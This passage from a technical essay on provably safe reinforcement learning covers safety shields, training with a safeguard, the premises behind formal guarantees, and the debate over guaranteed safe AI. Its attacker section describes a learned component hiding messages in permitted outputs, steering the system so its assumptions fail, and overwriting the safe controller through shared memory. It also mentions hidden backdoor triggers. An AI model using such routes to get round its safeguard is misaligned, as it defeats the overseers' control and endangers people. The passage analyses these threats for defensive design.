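The proposals −0.6, −1 and −2 all become −0.5, so they lead to the same position and the same reward. The component gets no information about which was closest to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

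Many learning algorithms train an actor network, which proposes actions, together with a critic network, which estimates the total future reward. Training shifts the actor's proposals in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. With the safeguard in place, a perfect critic gives all commands below −0.5 the same value. Its estimate has no slope there, so training doesn't change a proposal of −2. If the safest and best command is 0, the actor may never learn to propose it.

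When a controller has several outputs, the correction can leave part of the learning signal intact. For example, if safety requires a ≥ 0 and leaves b free, the proposals (a, b) = (−1, 3) and (−5, 3) both become (0, 3). The actor can still learn to change b but gets no signal about a. At a corner where two limits meet, it can lose the signal for both outputs.

#### Two ways to train with a safeguard

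The safeguard can be part of the environment during training. The actor then proposes −2, the environment responds as if the command had been −0.5, and the critic has to learn this from data. Alternatively, the safeguard can be the last layer of the actor. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, and training passes the signal back through the safeguard:

change in reward per change in z = (change in reward per change in y) × (change in y per change in z)

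For z below −0.5, the last factor is zero, so the product is zero even with a perfect critic.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same for both approaches. The training updates are also identical for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of states. The updates differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose actor outputs a single action. In the first approach, an imperfect critic may give the flat region a slight slope, which can help the actor leave it, whereas the zero factor in the second approach is always present.

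The tests covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the energy management of a building. With TD3 and no remedy, the approaches performed similarly on the pendulum, but treating the safeguard as part of the environment was clearly better on the other three. Several training runs with the safeguard inside the actor failed to converge.

#### Penalties and other remedies

Engineers usually fix this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, such as w(z − y)², where they choose the weight w. With w = 1, the penalty is 2.25 for the proposal −2, 0.25 for −1 and 0.01 for −0.6. The three proposals now have different rewards, so the actor can learn to move towards −0.5.

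A penalty in the reward doesn't help when the safeguard is the last layer of the actor, because the zero factor remains. Researchers have therefore added the distance between z and y directly to the quantity that training minimises. This moves proposals only to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to estimate all future penalties, which can also teach the actor to stay away from the edge.

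With TD3, both remedies improved results on all four tasks. The second critic was better on three, while the simpler remedy was better on the navigation task, where the best route runs close to obstacles. On every task, the better of the two did at least as well as penalties with the safeguard in the environment, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computation.

Penalties can also reduce performance. On the pendulum, a large penalty weight could reduce it considerably. On the navigation task, penalties slightly reduced the performance of A2C, an algorithm that picks actions at random. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task in that setting. They didn't test random replacement, so their work helps explain the earlier benchmark but doesn't repeat its comparison.

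*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar problem when the training signal is passed back through a safeguard. Projection onto the edge of the safe set reduced performance more than ray masking, which moves each proposed action along a line towards the middle of the set. Ray masking keeps different proposals distinct, but it also changes proposals that were already safe. Adding a training term that discourages unsafe proposals usually improved both methods.

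#### Training and running with the same safeguard

A safeguard doesn't have to reduce what a learner can eventually achieve. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues (2025) prove that if a filter is permissive enough, the best policy trained with it earns as much in the long run as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on after training. They recommend the most permissive filter available. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly an algorithm will find the best policy, and a flat learning signal can still slow the search.

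*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same principle to robots that play a competitive game. Each policy trains with the filter it will use later and can learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. The filter searches for a safe action close to the one the policy proposes and uses a learned fallback if it finds none.

Engineers can place a finished component behind the adaptive controller without retraining it, and then the learning signal doesn't matter. If they train the component there, needless corrections become a problem. A component trained behind the Strix controller from the running example could never learn that −5 works better than 2, and a penalty based on the size of the correction would teach it to stop proposing −5 even where that is safe. Training behind a shield that uses the whole winning region and all the reactions avoids this.

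## What the guarantee assumes and what it leaves out

The correctness theorem for the adaptive controller is about numbers: the inputs that the controller receives and the outputs that it computes. To conclude that a machine won't cause a particular harm, an engineer needs a longer argument, with six premises:

1. The specification rules out the harm.
2. The specification is realisable under its stated assumptions about the environment.
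3. The real environment obeys those assumptions.
4. The inputs that the controller receives are true.
5. The running code computes the same function as the one in the proof.
6. Every output arrives in time, and the machine carries it out.

If all six premises are true, the harm doesn't occur. Synthesis establishes only whether the specification is realisable. The engineer has to support the other premises separately, and if any premise is false, the harm can occur.

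### Specifications that permit the harm

The robot that Kim and colleagues place on a line, at position x with next step a, must never go below zero. They write this requirement as

(x < 1) → ¬(a < −1)

The formula permits the harm, because at x = 0.5 it allows a step of −0.9, which takes the robot to −0.4. At x = 1 it sets no limit, so it also allows a step of −5. The paper describes the example as highly simplified, and its navigation shield uses other rules. But an adaptive controller built from this formula would satisfy it on every run and still leave a proposed step of −0.9 at x = 0.5 unchanged.

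An engineer can catch such mistakes by writing down the harm separately and using a solver to search for a counterexample. Here the solver would search for a position x ≥ 0 and a step a that satisfy the formula but make x + a negative, and it would find a pair such as x = 0.5 and a = −0.9. For the rule x + a ≥ 0, it would find none. Someone has to state the requirement twice and supply the law of motion, and the check covers only harms that someone has thought of.

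Tumova and colleagues describe other ways to produce a specification. Some tools accept structured English, and others learn formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour. Recent work uses large language models to translate ordinary language, and some of it considers guarantees that the translation is correct. But a correct translation still omits whatever the request omitted, and a formula learned from examples may permit a harm that the examples didn't include.

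### Requirements that no controller can meet

If the requirements conflict, the synthesis tool reports that no controller exists, and the engineer usually has to weaken them. According to Krasowski and colleagues, engineers often replace safety with "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count violations that other agents cause and the system can't avoid. This makes the specification realisable but weakens the guarantee. A car that another driver hits while it waits at a red light meets the weaker requirement, even though its passengers may be injured.

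A specification can also be realisable only because its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose it has the form "if the assumptions always hold, the requirements always hold", and the assumptions include x ≥ 10 and, by mistake, x ≤ 5. No run satisfies both, so every controller satisfies the specification, and the synthesis tool can return one that doesn't enforce the requirements. A satisfiability check on the assumptions finds this error with little computation, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

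### Environments that break the assumptions

The vehicle in the earlier example must not cross the line at x = 0 and follows the rule u ≥ −x. At x = 0.5, the safe controller changes a proposed u of −2 to −0.5, which should take the vehicle exactly to the line. If a gust of wind pushes it another 10 centimetres, it ends up past the line, at x = −0.1.

The usual remedy is a conformant model, Krasowski and colleagues' term for a model that can be much simpler than the real system but must include everything relevant to safety that the real system might do. If wind can move the vehicle by up to 0.2 metres per step, the rule becomes u ≥ −x + 0.2. The safe controller then changes the proposed −2 to −0.3, and the vehicle ends up between 0 and 0.4.

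A more cautious model can make a specification unrealisable. In this example, the vehicle can no longer aim for a point within 0.2 metres of the line, even on a calm day. If a wall at x = 0.3 limits it on the other side, it has to aim for an x of at least 0.2 and at most 0.1, which is impossible.

Sometimes nobody can give a reliable limit. Könighofer and colleagues point out that assuming sensors and actuators never fail is too optimistic, while assuming they always fail leaves no useful controller. They recommend using failure probabilities between these extremes. In one of their simulations, a drone delivers a package near buildings, and at each step the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. They compared shields that limited the crash risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. With the 0% limit, the drone learned to fly the long way round a building and earned less reward.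 With the other limits, it could fly between the buildings and learned faster than with no shield, but it crashed more often than with the 0% limit.

What happens after an assumption fails depends on how the engineer wrote it. Compare these two specifications:

- □(x ≥ 0) → □(y ≤ x)
- □[ (x ≥ 0) → (y ≤ x) ]

Under the first form, a single input of −1 makes the left side false and the whole formula true, so the controller may output anything for the rest of the run. Under the second, the requirement applies again as soon as x is back above zero. This step-by-step form is safer but stricter, and some specifications are realisable only in the weaker form.

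A monitor can also check the assumptions while the system runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends pairing such a monitor with a trustworthy backup, because switching off a self-driving car's controller at speed isn't safe. The backup needs its own specification, with weaker assumptions about the environment. The monitor must also warn early enough for the backup to act, which means detecting the gust before the vehicle crosses the line.

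### False inputs

Suppose the vehicle is at 0.5 but its sensor reports 0.7. The controller changes the proposal from −2 to −0.7, and the vehicle ends at −0.2. The controller's record shows no mistake, because −0.7 is permitted at a position of 0.7.

If the error is never more than 0.2, the controller can subtract 0.2 from every reading. It would then output −0.5 for a reading of 0.7, and the vehicle would stop at the line in the worst case. When the reading is correct, the vehicle stops 0.2 metres short. This margin is added to the one for wind, so the vehicle must aim for a point 0.4 metres from the line.

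Tumova and colleagues describe a measure, called robustness, that helps set such margins. The robustness of a run is the amount by which it satisfies its specification. For the vehicle, this is its smallest distance from the line. If the recorded robustness is 0.3 and the sensor error is at most 0.2, the vehicle stayed behind the line. A controller that returns the nearest permitted value tends to leave little of this distance.

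A safety margin can't compensate for classification errors. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. If the camera software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the shield won't apply its rules about pedestrians.

Redundant sensors reduce this risk. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if two components each fail at most once in n uses and the failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. For n = 1,000, that is once in a million. But two cameras in the same fog don't fail independently, so the engineer needs different kinds of sensor and a rule for what to do when they disagree.

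If part of the situation is hidden, the safe controller can choose only outputs that are safe in every situation that fits the readings. Könighofer and colleagues report that such conservative controllers exist for non-trivial examples, although finding the best behaviour under partial observation is hard and sometimes undecidable.

### Code that differs from the proved function

The prototype of Rodríguez and colleagues relies on Strix, AEval and the SMT solver Z3, any of which could contain bugs. The prototype uses Z3 for queries about numbers, and AEval also uses it, so a single bug in Z3 could affect several parts of the controller.

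An engineer can avoid trusting these tools by checking their results:

- A model checker can test the Boolean controller against the Boolean specification.
- A different solver can search for an input and a proposal for which a Skolem function returns a value that doesn't fit the choice.
- A solver can confirm that every possible input belongs to one of the listed classes.

Some mistakes in the abstraction are also detectable. If the list of reactions contains an impossible choice, the provider formula for that choice is false and has no Skolem function. If a choice is missing, the controller has fewer options but remains correct. For instance, without c₄, a synthesis tool would wrongly report that no controller exists for the running example, but this error is not dangerous.

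#### Exact arithmetic and computer arithmetic

The proofs use exact numbers of unlimited size, and most programs don't. For the specification □(y > x) over the integers, the function h(x) = x + 1 is correct. On a computer, it can fail in two ways:

- The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. On most processors, adding 1 gives −2,147,483,648.
- Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can't represent every integer above 2⁵³, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵. At x = 2⁵³, adding 1 gives x again, so y equals x.

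In the 32-bit case, the function is faulty, but the specification is also unrealisable. If x is already the largest number the machine can store, no permitted y exists, even though the specification is realisable over the integers.

Rounding errors also affect fractions of ordinary size. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly above 0.3. A partitioner that tests whether a + b ≤ 0.3 would put the inputs 0.1 and 0.2 in the wrong class, and the Boolean controller might then pick a choice that the true inputs don't allow.

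An engineer can limit the inputs to a range in which nothing overflows, but the guarantee then also assumes that the environment keeps them within that range. Measuring in whole millimetres instead of fractions of a metre keeps linear calculations exact, but the sines and cosines in a robot's collision rules still have to be rounded, so the specification needs a margin larger than the rounding error. Exact fractions avoid rounding, but they can become very long, which makes calculations slower and their duration harder to predict.

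#### Compilers and machine-checked proofs

A compiler can introduce errors when it translates a correct program into machine code. One remedy is to use a compiler that has itself been proved correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, an optimising compiler for the language C, as an early success. Using CompCert ties a project to one language and one compiler.

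The alternative is to prove properties of the machine code directly, so that the compiler no longer matters. This now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to read all those lines. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that such a proof checker is small and itself verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing.

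According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of the Linux operating system on RISC-V processors. They show that the programs exit normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed internal checks.

That property is too weak for a controller, because a program that always outputs 3 never crashes but violates the running example's specification. The adaptive controller needs a proof that its machine code computes the right function, such as max(2, min(x, z)). The code for such a function is tiny compared with a software library, so a proof should now be feasible. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are far more widely used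 than RISC-V but harder to model.

A proof about machine code still relies on a model of the processor. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. They favour building systems up from simple sensors, memory chips and processors that each have a physics-based proof and reveal any tampering. This would require new hardware at every level.

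### Late outputs and failed actuators

A correct output can arrive too late. For the TurtleBot shield, the partitioner alone took up to 50 milliseconds per step, and a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in that time. Most published timings are averages, but meeting a deadline depends on the slowest step.

If Skolem functions replace the solver, the engineer can calculate the provider's longest possible running time and add a timer that triggers a fallback if an output is late. This takes extra analysis, and the fallback has to be safe in every situation where the timer might go off.

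The engineer can also allow a full step for the calculation, but then the controller must choose its output before it receives the current input. This can make a specification unrealisable. For example, the environment can now always violate □(y > x) by picking an x equal to y. The running example remains realisable because the output 2 is always correct, but the learned component loses most of its influence. Since x might be 2, no output above 2 is safe, so the controller changes a proposal of 60 to 2 even if x turns out to be 100.

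The guarantee also assumes that the machine carries out the command. If worn brakes turn a command of −0.5 into −0.6, the vehicle crosses the line by 10 centimetres. A margin can cover small errors like this, but if the motor is stuck at full speed, the vehicle needs a second way to stop.

### What an attacker can do

The proof treats proposals and inputs as an opponent's moves, so it shows directly which attacks can succeed. The table assumes that sensors and actuators work correctly unless the attacker controls them.

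| What the attacker controls | Can the attacker break the specification? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The learned component | No | Alternates between proposing 2 and 100 while x stays at 100 |
| The environment, within the stated assumptions | No | Plays 0 and then 2, which leaves only the output 2 |
| The sensors | Yes | Reports 50 when x is 2 |
| The controller's code or the actuators | Yes | Turns an output of 2 into 3 |

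#### Control of the learned component

An attacker who controls the learned component can pick the worst permitted output at every step. When x is 100, the controller in the running example passes on any proposal from 2 to 100, so the attacker can make the output jump by 98 at every step, which might wear out a motor. The attacker can also hold the vehicle at the line forever, so that it never delivers anything.

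The attacker can also use permitted outputs to send a secret message. A choice among 99 values carries about 6.6 bits per step to anyone who can observe the output. Linear temporal logic can't express a general ban on this, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on how the output would differ if the secret were different. Requirements that compare several runs are called hyperproperties. Dalrymple and colleagues include them among possible safety specifications, but the method of Rodríguez and colleagues checks one run at a time.

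A cleverer attack uses permitted outputs to make one of the premises false. The attacker might steer the vehicle onto ice, where its assumed braking distance is wrong, or turn its camera towards the sun. The theorem still holds for the numbers that the controller receives, but the vehicle may crash. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification require the system to stay within the conditions for which its model is accurate, but the engineer then has to know where those conditions end.

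The guarantee assumes that the learned component can only send proposals. If it shares memory or a processor with the safe controller, an attacker might overwrite the safe controller's code or delay its outputs. Separate hardware prevents this but costs more. To find out how much damage permitted outputs can do, an engineer can replace the learned component in a simulation with a program trained to cause as much harm as possible.

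#### Control of the sensors

Suppose the true inputs are 0 and then 2, so that the only permitted output at the second step is 2. An attacker changes the second reading to 50. The learned component and the controller both receive this reading, so the component proposes 50 and the controller accepts it. The output is 48 above the permitted value, but the controller logs no violation.

The basic provider would have resisted this attack because it always outputs 2, which is correct for every input. The system became vulnerable only when the controller began to use the freedom that high readings seemed to give it. This suggests that when two sensors disagree, the controller can protect the system by ignoring proposals and returning an output that is safe for any reading. The vehicle can do this by stopping, but some specifications have no such output. Under □(y > x), for example, every fixed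 y is wrong for some x.

Cryptographically signing sensor messages stops an attacker from altering them on the way to the controller. It doesn't help if the attacker shines a laser into the sensor, because the sensor then signs a false reading.

### What the guarantee never promises

Three things remain outside the guarantee even if all six premises are true:

- The system may not complete its task. A vehicle that never moves satisfies u ≥ −x forever.
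- Corrections can be arbitrarily large. In the running example, a proposal of −1,000 becomes 2, and a lower proposal would be moved further.
- The system may cause a harm that nobody specified.

The engineer can write parts of the task into the specification, but many tasks depend on things the controller can't force. If someone has blocked the only road to the destination, no safe controller will reach it.

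Limiting the proposals can limit the corrections. If the learned component can only propose integers from 0 to 100, the largest correction in the running example is 98, from 100 to 2. Adding "the output is always within 5 of the proposal" to the specification makes it unrealisable, because when the output must be at least 2 and the proposal is −10, no number satisfies both conditions.

Enforcing an incomplete specification can cause harm. Suppose a person steps into the vehicle's path from the side away from the line, and the learned component proposes −2 to avoid them. The controller changes this to −0.5 to keep the vehicle from crossing the line, and the vehicle hits the person. If crossing the line would only have scratched the paint, the correction made things worse. The engineer could rank the two requirements, but only after realising that they might conflict.

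### The dispute over guarantees for general AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees of this kind to much more capable AI systems, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. The AI system can remain a black box as long as its outputs pass the verifier.

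The main argument is that testing isn't enough for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. A developer could also hide a trigger for harmful behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find. The argument includes a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

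The adaptive controller is a small example of the same approach, with a hand-written specification and a formal proof. But its specification relates inputs to outputs, whereas harm is usually an outcome in the world. The sum x + u is enough to connect the vehicle's inputs and outputs to the outcome, but whether a chatbot's medical advice causes harm also depends on the patient's body and decisions.

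#### Objections about specifications

Nobody has a formal definition of harm that works in every situation, as Dalrymple and colleagues accept. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. An easily measured substitute may work until a system starts optimising for it (Goodhart's law). For example, if a specification limits the score a toxicity detector gives a text, a capable system may find harmful texts with low scores. Learning the specification from human behaviour is also difficult, because most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is.

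They offer several replies:

- Some useful specifications are narrow. A DNA synthesiser could provably refuse to make certain pathogens, and a program translated into another language should behave like the original.
- A specification can be stricter than necessary, so that it rules out harm without defining it exactly.
- AI systems can propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates differ.
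- Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do.

The case for narrow specifications is convincing, and the adaptive controller supports it. The point that other approaches also have difficulty defining harm is weaker, because although it is true, it doesn't help define harm. Stricter specifications have the same drawback as the wider margins for the vehicle, since a system that must avoid everything that might be harmful may be unable to do anything useful.

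#### Objections about world models

Critics can also argue that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In their example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee accounts for model error, but over many steps it is strong only if the model is extremely accurate. A system that makes ten decisions per second takes 288,000 steps in eight hours. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for those eight hours is only about 75%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about 3.5 in a billion.

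Human behaviour is hard to predict, so one proposal is to use a model that lists everything a person might do and a proof that covers every case. The same method is already used for the wind acting on the vehicle. In both cases, if the list is long enough to be realistic, there may be no action that is safe in every case.

They also argue that an AI system can only be seriously dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. They conclude that if such models are possible, developers can use them for safety too. But a model that is good enough for one dangerous plan to succeed may not cover every way things could go wrong, which a guarantee requires.

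Their remaining reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it helps regulators, who can then examine and reject particular assumptions, although an explicit assumption can still be false.

#### Developments in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software required scarce specialists, and they proposed training AI systems to do the work. That has largely happened. In late 2025, the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reported that language models asked to write a program and a proof that it met a given specification succeeded in 27% of tasks in the language Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem,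 which Claude had written in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of Lean. Proofs for 123 software libraries followed in October.

Proofs have become easier to produce, but this hasn't settled the dispute, because a proof doesn't help if the specification or model is wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer asked a language model to describe a piece of software formally and got 16 sets of corrections for real bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but their argument doesn't depend on that. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the technology,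 but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified".

There has been less progress on world models. Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* that current methods for verifying a system while it learns depend on assumptions that "collapse" in open-ended settings. Some methods need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, others need fully known dynamics, and others don't scale to large problems.

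Delgrange proposes that the system learn its world model and keep measuring how far that model can be trusted. In one example, a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mainly in the central corridor discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe but has no data on the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. When the robot meets something entirely new, a language model would write a new world model as a program, and the verifier would check the program and return any errors to the language model.

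Delgrange presents a research agenda, not a working system, and lists the steps that are still missing. Existing estimates of a model's error tend to assume that the data always comes from the same conditions or that the system has already explored every situation. A robot that learns new behaviour breaks both assumptions.
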